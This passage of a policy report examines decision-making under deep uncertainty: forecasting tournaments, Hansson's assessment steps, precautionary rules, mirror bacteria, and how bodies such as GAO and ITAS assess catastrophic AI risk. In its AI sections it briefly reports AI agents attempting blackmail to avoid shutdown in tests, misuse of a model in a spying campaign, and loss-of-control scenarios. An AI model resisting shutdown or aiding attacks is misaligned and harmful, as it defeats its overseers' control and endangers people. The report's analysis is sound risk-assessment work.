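The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of discussion. They point out that this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on each other's evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried others were.

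The format may be partly to blame. Participants debated 59 questions, mostly through written comments, and some later complained that they had waited more than a week for a reply. The choice of experts may also have widened the gap, since a different group might have been less worried. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

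An accompanying survey of the public raises the more troubling possibility that estimates may depend on how the question is asked. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent when the organizers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The wording probably affected the superforecasters and experts less, since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and many of the experts already had settled views, but the organizers did not test this on either group.

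*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the danger of biological disasters. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, while accepting that they may be wrong. The forecasts may well be the best available, since they came with written reasons and many hours of debate, but this does not show that they are accurate.

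By mid-2025, the organizers could score 38 of the short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
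| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For instance, machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

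Individual participants in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between a person's short-term accuracy and their view of the long-term risks, so we cannot yet use the scores to decide which group to believe about extinction.

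The AI results still give the superforecasters a reason to reconsider, because by their own estimates faster progress should make them more worried. When the organizers asked them to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A fourfold increase from 0.38 percent would raise their estimate to about 1.5 percent, half the experts' figure.

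## How should one decide when no probability can be given?

The 2022 tournament gave people numbers to debate, but for many future technologies nobody can offer a number with any confidence. A government still has to fund the research, restrict it or leave it alone. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, point out that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists can supply probabilities.

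Hansson thinks decisions about new technologies are much more like entering an unmapped jungle than playing roulette. A roulette player can work out the chance of every outcome. An explorer knows that the jungle has snakes but not how likely a bite is, and may also meet dangerous species that nobody has described. He thinks risk analysts who treat decisions about new technologies like roulette give themselves an illusion of control.

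### Arguments from a bare possibility

When people can't assign probabilities, they often argue from what could happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere-possibility argument. Its negative form is that we should not do something because it could lead to a bad outcome, and its positive form is that we should do it because it could lead to a good one. In the debate over nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, critics said it could lead to implants that control people's minds, and enthusiasts said it could lead to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Each side saw how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own.

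Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory holds a new pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it could be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop, even though nobody has any evidence that it is. The argument that we should stop research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they could turn out to be toxic after many years, is much less convincing. The nanodevices could also cure people whom present treatments cannot, while the visitor gains nothing by pulling the trigger.

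Anyone can invent an unlimited number of arguments that an action might lead to disaster. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, and so might deciding against it. If a bare possibility of disaster were enough to rule out an action, it would rule out every action, including doing nothing.

### Hansson's five steps

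Hansson has given up on predicting the effects of technology, and in 2011 he proposed a five-step procedure for deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

The assessor begins by looking for possibilities that support different conclusions, including ones that nobody has raised. This helps the assessor avoid considering only familiar arguments or picking those that suit their own view. Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, thinks the danger of a biased selection is greatest when one side of a dispute has rich or passionate supporters and the other does not.

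Scientists then try to refute each possibility or make it more specific. Hansson's example is the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Scientists cannot prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in anyone, but they have found that autism is no more common among vaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. The remaining possibility is of the same kind as the possibility that skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream cause autism.

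The third step consists of two symmetry tests. In the test of alternative effects, the assessor asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could help prevent wars if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight. Hansson says the test makes people examine their assumptions, but he does not say which argument is stronger.

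An assessor applying the test of alternative causes asks whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Any useful new technology could do that, including whatever researchers would work on instead, so the fear is not a reason to reject nanotechnology in particular. The hope that nanotechnology will turn seawater into drinking water cheaply fails the same test, because until somebody has outlined a solution, it could just as well come from biotechnology.

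Both tests depend on judging what is "plausible", which seems to bring probabilities back in. Hansson replies that the word is there to stop people treating two possibilities as equal when there is evidence that they are not. If nobody can tell which is more plausible, they count as equal. This is a fair reply, but two assessors who disagree about plausibility will still get different results.

The fourth step is to judge how serious the surviving possibilities are. Hansson takes unknown dangers more seriously if the technology is fundamentally new, if its effects have no known limits in space or time, and if it interferes with a complex system such as an ecosystem, which people may be unable to restore. Suppose breeders offer a new species of earthworm that aerates the soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Hansson thinks it would be rational to refuse even if the breeders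 could answer every specific worry, because there could be dangers nobody has thought of. The same reasoning would not justify refusing the bridge, since engineers have built many bridges.

The last step is hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible future and asks whether the choice would be defensible, given what they knew when they made it. Suppose a factory owner calculates that a fire is too unlikely to justify the cost of sprinklers. An owner who buys them anyway can easily defend the expense if there is no fire, but one who doesn't will find it much harder to defend the calculation to the families of workers who die in a fire. Hansson observes that companies seldom defend a fatal accident as part of a policy that was beneficial overall, and instead express regret or blame someone else. However, they may respond this way more because of legal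 and public relations concerns than for ethical reasons.

The procedure has no formula, and two careful committees could follow it and reach different decisions. Hansson accepts this and thinks informal criteria are the best we can hope for.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Other writers have proposed simpler rules, which can be compared using an invented example. Biologists have designed a soil microbe that lets crops grow without fertilizer. It may be harmless, or it may spread and ruin farmland. A government can release it everywhere, try it on sealed sites first, or ban it. The numbers in the table are gains and losses compared with today, in arbitrary units, and nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

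| Option | Harmless, and harvests stay good | Harmless, and other crops fail | Microbe ruins farmland | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +20 | +50 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Sealed trial | +10 | +30 | −70 | −70 |
| Ban | 0 | −60 | 0 | −60 |

Under the maximin rule, the government picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which is the ban, at −60. But the rule ignores everything except the worst result. Even if the trial would bring a gain of 10,000 in both harmless columns, a government following maximin would give up that possible gain to avoid an extra loss of 10. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term side effect that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

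John Rawls, the American philosopher most closely associated with maximin, thought it suitable only when the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to intolerable results. The heart drug example fails the first condition because a probability is available. In the microbe example, people would care about the gains from better harvests, so it fails the second.

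The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the example, this rules out uncertainty as an excuse for releasing the microbe, but does not help the government choose between the trial and the ban. Phillips-Robins complains that such a flexible principle can offer little more than "Do something!" Still, uncertainty is a common excuse. In 1926, a year after experts had warned about leaded petrol, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting it.

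Under a strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may introduce a technology until its safety has been shown. This rules out releasing the microbe, and probably the trial too, because a sealed site can leak. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every option is often dangerous. Banning the microbe could leave people hungry when other crops fail, so a government that had to avoid every possible serious harm could not ban it either. Similarly, research on new pathogens might cause the next pandemic or help to stop it.

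Supporters can reply that whoever wants to introduce something new should bear the burden of proof, because we know more about the world without it. This works well for the earthworm but poorly when the present situation is dangerous. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) compares deciding whether to adopt a risky technology to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but a penniless person who needed medical treatment might reasonably consider it. So an assessor also has to find out how bad life would be without the technology.

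Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After months of study, they agreed in February 1975 to resume with safeguards. Hansson thinks the evidence since then shows they were right to resume, but complains that 44 years later activists were still describing the effects of genetic modification as largely unknown. Many countries also kept lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men long after better tests had made them unnecessary.

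Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. The government should avoid an option whose worst result is much worse than another's, unless doing so would be extraordinarily burdensome. In the example, the worst result of release (−1,000) is far worse than that of the trial (−70), and choosing the trial over release gives up at most 20 units if the microbe is harmless, so the government should not release it. But the worst result of a ban is only slightly better than that of the trial, and choosing the ban could give up 90 units, so the trial is the better choice.

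A critic could object that "much worse" and "extraordinarily burdensome" are vague enough for a government to justify almost anything. Sunstein's defenders can answer that politicians ought to make these value judgements openly, and that the rule identifies what they should compare. The rule still needs something like Hansson's tests to exclude far-fetched catastrophes, or anyone could stop a project by imagining a terrible enough result.

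The last approach is to look for an option that does tolerably well in many scenarios. Researchers at RAND developed it into a method called robust decision making. Analysts often measure how far an option falls short of the best one in each scenario. Here the largest shortfall is 1,000 for release, 110 for the ban and 70 for the trial. If the government can tolerate a shortfall of 100, only the trial is acceptable.

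The result depends on that limit. With a limit of 60, nothing passes, and with 120, the ban passes too. The result also depends on the choice of scenarios. If the analyst left out the column where the microbe ruins farmland, release would be the best option in every remaining scenario. Supporters reply that analysts can use computers to test thousands of combinations of assumptions, search for those that make a policy fail, and publish the results for several limits. This is a good answer to the charge that analysts pick convenient scenarios, but no computer search covers a danger that the model cannot represent. *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* suggests learning from safety engineers, whose work is much older than risk analysis. They often add a second barrier that works no matter why the first one fails.

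Phillips-Robins rejects the search for rules that do without probabilities. Someone who crosses a road must think an accident unlikely, even if they wouldn't put a number on it, and a government that chooses a policy is also making an implicit bet. We can work out the bet in the microbe example if we assume that other crops fail in a tenth of the cases where the microbe is harmless. Release then has the highest expected value if the chance of ruined farmland is below about 1.2 percent, the trial if it is between about 1.2 and 20 percent, and the ban if it is above about 20 percent.

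This gives the government no evidence about the true chance. The political theorist Jon Elster noted that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that we should improve poor estimates. Even for someone who sides with Elster, a rough estimate may be enough to decide, as it was for the spare transformers. Someone who puts the chance of ruin at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 15 percent can both support the trial.

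### Nordmann's objection

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that ethicists spend too much time on possible futures. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a common but misleading kind of argument, which starts from something that might one day be possible and concludes that we have a duty now. It is reasonable to say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research could succeed.

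Nordmann regards ethical concern as scarce, and objects to devoting it to futures that are not credible while existing technologies are changing people's lives. He also complains that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. But he accepts some warnings about the future, because they lead people to ask questions about the present. When scientists say that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues, for example, people ask whether it will continue and how to stop it.

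Hansson largely agrees, and accuses neuroethicists of neglecting patients. They have discussed mind-reading machines rather than changes in personality, which are a known side effect of brain surgery and a reasonable worry about new kinds of electrical implant.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this sort of criticism in 2008 by arguing that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is the best policy. She mentioned the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Hansson answers that evidence from cosmic rays had already shown that fear to be unfounded. But physicists could say so only because some of them had taken the fear seriously enough to check. Brey (2017) concedes that ethicists have much better information when they judge an established technology, but sees a big advantage in starting early, when they can still influence what people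 build.

Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. They included direct links between brains and computers, and machines so independent that the law might have to hold them responsible. Since then, brain implants in trials have let paralysed people produce speech through a computer, and companies have used AI agents with little supervision. Nordmann was right about the more extravagant claim, since no implant can read thoughts in general. Critics of research on AI risk often make a similar complaint about speculation.

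His objection is strongest against people who debate the ethics of a possibility before anyone has checked whether it is realistic. It is weaker against the checking itself, which usually takes a few specialists some months. The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* similarly distinguishes between using an imaginary technology only to test a moral principle and discussing something that might happen, and says philosophers should make clear which they are doing.

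### Cremer and Kemp's critique

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) are more concerned about who makes these judgements. They argue that a small group with unusual values has shaped research on existential risk. Under an influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached the highest feasible level of technology, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would disagree. They want researchers to separate the study of what could kill people from the question of which futures are best, and to put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

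They also criticize researchers for asking whether a single hazard could kill everyone, because the harm also depends on exposure (who and what is in the hazard's path), vulnerability (how easily they are harmed) and response (what people do about it). For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it struck infrastructure that many countries rely on. Spraying particles into the stratosphere might be fairly safe until a war or pandemic stopped it and temperatures rose sharply. Assessors can look for such weak points without knowing how likely the disaster is, as they did in the German blackout study.

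The response can also be dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they kept afterwards, and Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction could justify almost anything. They cite a paper in which Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone on Earth as a defence against very destructive technologies. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where leaders had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

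Cremer and Kemp reject the defense that these researchers only explore ideas and do not make decisions. They argue that the researchers seek influence and have it, since their ideas have reached the British government and the United Nations.

It is harder to show that wider participation would improve the judgements. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of stronger individual problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed that result, which also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. The public's estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 survey also changed greatly with the wording of the question. This suggests that citizens are better placed to decide which risks are worth taking than to estimate how large the risks are.

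Future generations cannot take part in citizens' assemblies, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing distant disasters. Cremer and Kemp respond that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. They also acknowledge a common complaint that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If so, public participation could lead governments to reject technologies that would reduce other dangers.

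Studying vulnerability has limits too, because an assessor needs some idea of the hazard to know whether a defence would survive it. Cremer and Kemp agree that researchers should keep studying hazards.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. None exists. In RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

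Until recently, some biologists considered creating mirror bacteria an attractive goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). One hope was to make medicines from mirror molecules, which the body tends to break down more slowly. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that companies could have used mirror bacteria to produce such drugs in large quantities. Enthusiasm began to fade when synthetic biologists discussed the idea with scientists in other fields.

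In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that the bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale, and that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the warning as a call for a moratorium and a public dialogue.

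The group had no past cases to count, so it argued from general biology. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop one whose molecules had mirror-image shapes. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some members of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own earlier research.

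Other parts of the argument are less certain, and nobody can test the whole argument without making mirror bacteria. The bacteria might find relatively little usable food in nature, although The Biologist reports that a lack of predators might let them spread anyway. BBC Science Focus reports that the human immune system could detect and attack a mirror bacterium, but that antibodies would not work against it.

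Scientists also disagree about how much research to stop. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban the work or restrict it heavily. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that the distant prospect of a mirror organism does not justify halting research on the molecules. The dispute is hard to settle because some tools for making useful mirror molecules could also help to make a mirror cell.

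CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how scientists in other countries took up the subject. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester have held meetings or talks on it. The US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The proceedings record a discussion and do not have the standing of the academies' consensus reports, in which a committee agrees on its findings. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which scientists who issued the warning have organized meetings, requested the workshop, so it was not a fully independent check on their conclusions.

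In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, because mirror life could threaten the whole world no matter who made it. RAND considers secrecy impractical and destabilizing, since the materials and skills are available in many countries. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to explain such an unfamiliar danger.

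### Hansson's steps applied to mirror life

The analysis below applies Hansson's steps to the decision about whether to create a mirror bacterium. It is original to this report and does not cover research on single mirror molecules.

Possible outcomes can be cited both for and against banning a technology. A mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe, or it could make valuable medicines cheaper. A ban could prevent the catastrophe, but it could also drive the work into secret laboratories or leave the world less prepared if someone broke the ban.

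Scientists evaluating mirror life have made the feared catastrophe more specific by identifying particular defences that might fail. Other scientists can study many of these without making a mirror organism. However, the decisive experiment would be to create the organism people fear, whereas chemists could disprove polywater by repeating the original experiments.

The possibility of catastrophe passes the test of alternative effects. Cheaper medicines would be a real benefit, but a less urgent one than preventing a worldwide catastrophe, and chemists can already make some mirror molecules without bacteria. The result of the test of alternative causes depends on whether every country stops. If nobody makes mirror bacteria, there is no known way for this catastrophe to happen, but if one country stops and another continues, it still could. The argument therefore supports an international agreement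 much more strongly than a ban in a single country.

Mirror life also meets all of Hansson's criteria of seriousness. It would be "a radical departure from known life", according to the warning quoted by IFLScience. A mirror bacterium that could multiply in nature would have no obvious limit in space or time, and it would interfere with ecosystems that people might be unable to restore.

Finally, we can ask how well we could defend each choice in hindsight. Suppose scientists do not make mirror bacteria, and later research shows that they would have been harmless. The world would have lost some years of research and perhaps some cheaper drugs, but the decision would be easy to defend, and scientists could still make the bacteria then. If scientists instead made the bacteria and a catastrophe followed, they could hardly defend having done so after a detailed warning that nobody had refuted.

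On present evidence, the steps favour not creating mirror bacteria. That could change if the bacteria became the only way to treat a terrible disease, or if research on mirror molecules showed that ordinary defences would work against the bacteria. Governments could set a date to review any moratorium, so that it does not stay in place after the evidence stops supporting it.

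## How are the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence being assessed?

Two groups of researchers study how badly artificial intelligence (AI) could turn out. Technology assessors mostly examine the effects AI already has and the claims people make about its future. Risk modellers start from a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and work out what would have to happen first. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

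### What assessment bodies have published

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, affects people and the environment. Data centres used about 4 percent of American electricity in 2022, but GAO could not determine how much of that demand came from generative AI. The report also describes five risks to people, including unsafe systems that give false information or help someone do harm. GAO found it hard to reach definite conclusions about these risks because the technology was changing fast and developers did not disclose some key technical information. An assessor could describe such risks well without considering an outcome on the scale of a society.

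GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In one study, the best agent finished about 30 percent of its software tasks by itself. GAO warned that an agent might misinterpret its user's goal or act unethically to reach it, and mentioned a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also said that many existing tests are unsuitable for agents because they do not measure how an agent interacts with other systems. GAO ended with questions for policymakers about testing, oversight and jobs, and did not explore how much harm an unsupervised agent could do.

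GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on a literature review, interviews with officials, academics and companies, and a several-day meeting of experts. GAO found that attackers had begun using agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. It offered 16 policy options, two of which would help against failures that nobody predicted. Organizations could keep a simpler rule-based system ready in case the AI fails, and could require a person to approve any action with serious consequences. A committee can support both without knowing how likely a failure is. But GAO found no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defence, and anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would need such a measure.

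Congress's requests help explain this focus on the present. The House Science Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine current AI laws and regulations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked how violent extremists' use of AI "has changed" their ability to commit terrorism. GAO can answer that question without considering what extremists might be able to do in 2030.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* in 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT was released. The foundation proposed that Congress order GAO to conduct a technology assessment of catastrophic AI risks, covering misinformation, cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure, and AGI. A 2019 GAO article had called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The foundation thought this was out of date and cited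 two forecasts that gave a 50 percent chance of very advanced AI by 2055 or 2060.

GAO has since studied cyberattacks in detail, but none of its three AI studies above is the assessment the foundation wanted. A weakness of the proposal was that it called for GAO to study the publications of AI safety and forecasting groups, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These groups had thought about the subject the longest, but many of their members were already convinced that the danger was serious, so GAO would have needed to consult critics as well.

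*What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* (2025), from the European Parliament's technology assessment panel (STOA), examines weaknesses that more data and computing power might not fix. STOA thinks the pursuit of AGI may have drawn money and attention away from other approaches to AI. Both a slowdown and continued progress are worth planning for. STOA's workshops have covered more immediate subjects. García Higuera (2025) describes one on the benefits and risks of using AI in science, and the European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026) describes one on tools that could help citizens influence European policy.

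EPTA, the network of parliamentary assessment offices, lists an ongoing German project on the potential and risks of AI agents. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to give governments a shared evidence base. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) assesses AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. Neither GAO nor STOA appears to have traced how an AI catastrophe would spread from sector to sector, as the German parliament's office did for a long blackout.

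### The Karlsruhe project

ITAS, the institute in Karlsruhe that works for the German parliament, has studied whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Its *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* describes the project, which the federal research ministry funded from 2024 to 2025. The researchers planned to review the literature, run a Delphi survey based on the review, and then interview experts about what the results meant for Germany. The institute's list of publications from the project includes the literature review but no results from the Delphi survey.

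The institute also offered up to €70,000 for an outside report on the technical side. ITAS's *Existential risk of AI* asks bidders to focus on the conditions that would have to hold for a loss of control and how far current systems already meet them. It also asks whether testing capabilities one at a time makes sense if the danger comes from a combination of them.

One part of the report was to examine instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any goal. The institute asked whether this is only an assumption or follows from how advanced AI works, and whether existing systems provide evidence for it. It told bidders to separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture.

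Testing whether a particular system resists being switched off under particular conditions is a sensible way to study an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody can check a claim that AI might one day escape control. Hansson's second step, making a possibility specific enough to refute, requires the same kind of work.

### The review of 81 papers

*AI going rogue?*, the project's literature review (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, January 2026), examines what academic writers take for granted when they describe AI as an existential risk. It uses vision assessment, which studies claims about a technology's future.

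Three researchers searched two large databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They found 233 items that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that referred to rogue or uncontrollable AI. Removing duplicates left 188. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three read each paper, using a shared list of questions to find out how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and what economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

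Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks (standard tests of performance). Bareis and colleagues object that good results on a narrow test do not establish general ability. A considerable share also referred to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state. One author set the boundary between the short and long term at the point when AI becomes conscious of itself. Some authors considered this very likely or inevitable, although philosophers and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether it is possible. Authors also often went from discussing AI to discussing AGI without clearly defining AGI.

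Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common. One author argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 percent. The reviewers think such numbers make a guess look like a measurement and the person guessing look like an expert. Such numbers can also make action seem obligatory. If a writer claims that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by some percentage, opposing it starts to seem reckless.

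Almost none of the papers discussed the computer chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that AI would not keep improving ever faster, because hardware was improving more slowly and research was becoming less productive. Another author compared uncontrollable AI to an economic system in which companies already manipulate people for profit.

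Bareis and colleagues concluded that the feared futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. A wishful worry is a problem it would be nice to have, compared with the problems we face. They advise studying how AI is embedded in society now, including who owns the infrastructure and who depends on it, instead of concentrating on the greatest possible harm. They still think speculation can usefully free people from habits of thought, but want it to start from known facts and constraints.

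A list of questions can help readers judge a claim about existential risk. Does the claim's author expect AI's abilities to grow steadily, ever faster, or at a rate that depends on circumstances? What would count as proof that people had lost control of AI? Does the author or the author's employer gain from drawing attention to AI?

### Is the advice sound?

The review makes a good case that much of this literature is weak. A probability of extinction means little if its author has not said what AGI is or how it would cause extinction. The background conditions missing from this literature also matter for policy. If dangerous AI needs an enormous data centre, a government can find and regulate the data centre. If a few companies control the most capable systems, the government has to deal with only those companies.

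But weak papers in favour of a conclusion do not show that it is false. Bareis and colleagues say that these futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged by their plausibility. Their main evidence against that plausibility is the poor quality of the arguments they read.

That evidence is limited because Bareis and colleagues included only indexed, peer-reviewed papers, which they expected to be better argued. AI researchers publish many of their experiments as preprints or company reports. The search would also have missed any paper about a model deceiving its users that contained none of the search terms. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover every publication, and suspect that critics of the existential risk debate also publish elsewhere.

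The objection about consciousness also applies to only some of the arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) assumes neither consciousness nor hostility. A system with a badly specified goal could do great harm because more resources or continued operation would help it reach that goal. Researchers can test whether it would do so by studying its behaviour.

Some of the review's political claims are also doubtful. Bareis and colleagues say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in a 2023 manifesto, and Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

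AI systems have also changed since September 2024, when the most widely used ones mainly answered questions. Agents now do long stretches of professional work with little help. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. GAO describes an attacker, exposed in June 2026, who used several agents to search security research for new techniques and test malicious code against different security products.

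These events make it much harder to dismiss planning and hacking by AI as speculation. They also weaken Thorstad's argument, since hardware limits have not so far prevented rapid progress. But none of them comes close to a permanent loss of human control. The blackmail test provides only limited evidence, because Anthropic designed a scenario that left its models few other ways to avoid replacement. It shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

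Another case supports the reviewers' advice. In February 2026, according to GAO, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen credentials to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. AI extended the attacker's reach, but carelessness about basic security let the attacker in, and a study of the model alone would have missed that.

The advice therefore seems right about what to study, but wrong to present that work as an alternative to studying the worst outcomes. The harm from a failure depends on what people have connected to the AI. If a hospital or power company cannot operate without the AI, that is a problem today and would be a much bigger one in a catastrophe.

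### Starting from the catastrophe

Risk modellers took most of their early methods from other industries. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques that companies trying to build AGI could use to assess catastrophic risks. Three of them (scenarios, Delphi surveys and cross-impact analysis) were already standard in technology assessment. Others, such as bow tie analysis, came from safety engineering. In a bow tie analysis, the analyst puts a dangerous event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right. Koessler and Schuett thought that these techniques would not be enough for catastrophic AI risks, but that companies had no excuse for skipping them.

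Later researchers have tried to describe particular catastrophes in more detail. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complained that people usually describe extinction from AI vaguely, without showing how today's systems could lead to it. Chin examined six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

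For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with advanced knowledge of biology, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass death. The model's knowledge does no harm in itself and could also help researchers develop medicines. A flowchart sets out the steps in between, so that an analyst can look for a way to block each one.

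Chin also classifies each risk by seven properties, including whether the harm is intentional and whether it spreads beyond the people involved. Some of the choices are debatable. Chin labels the harm from these weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, but a contagious germ could kill people on the other side of the world. An official who relied on that label might pay too little attention to international warning systems.

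### A pathway with numbers

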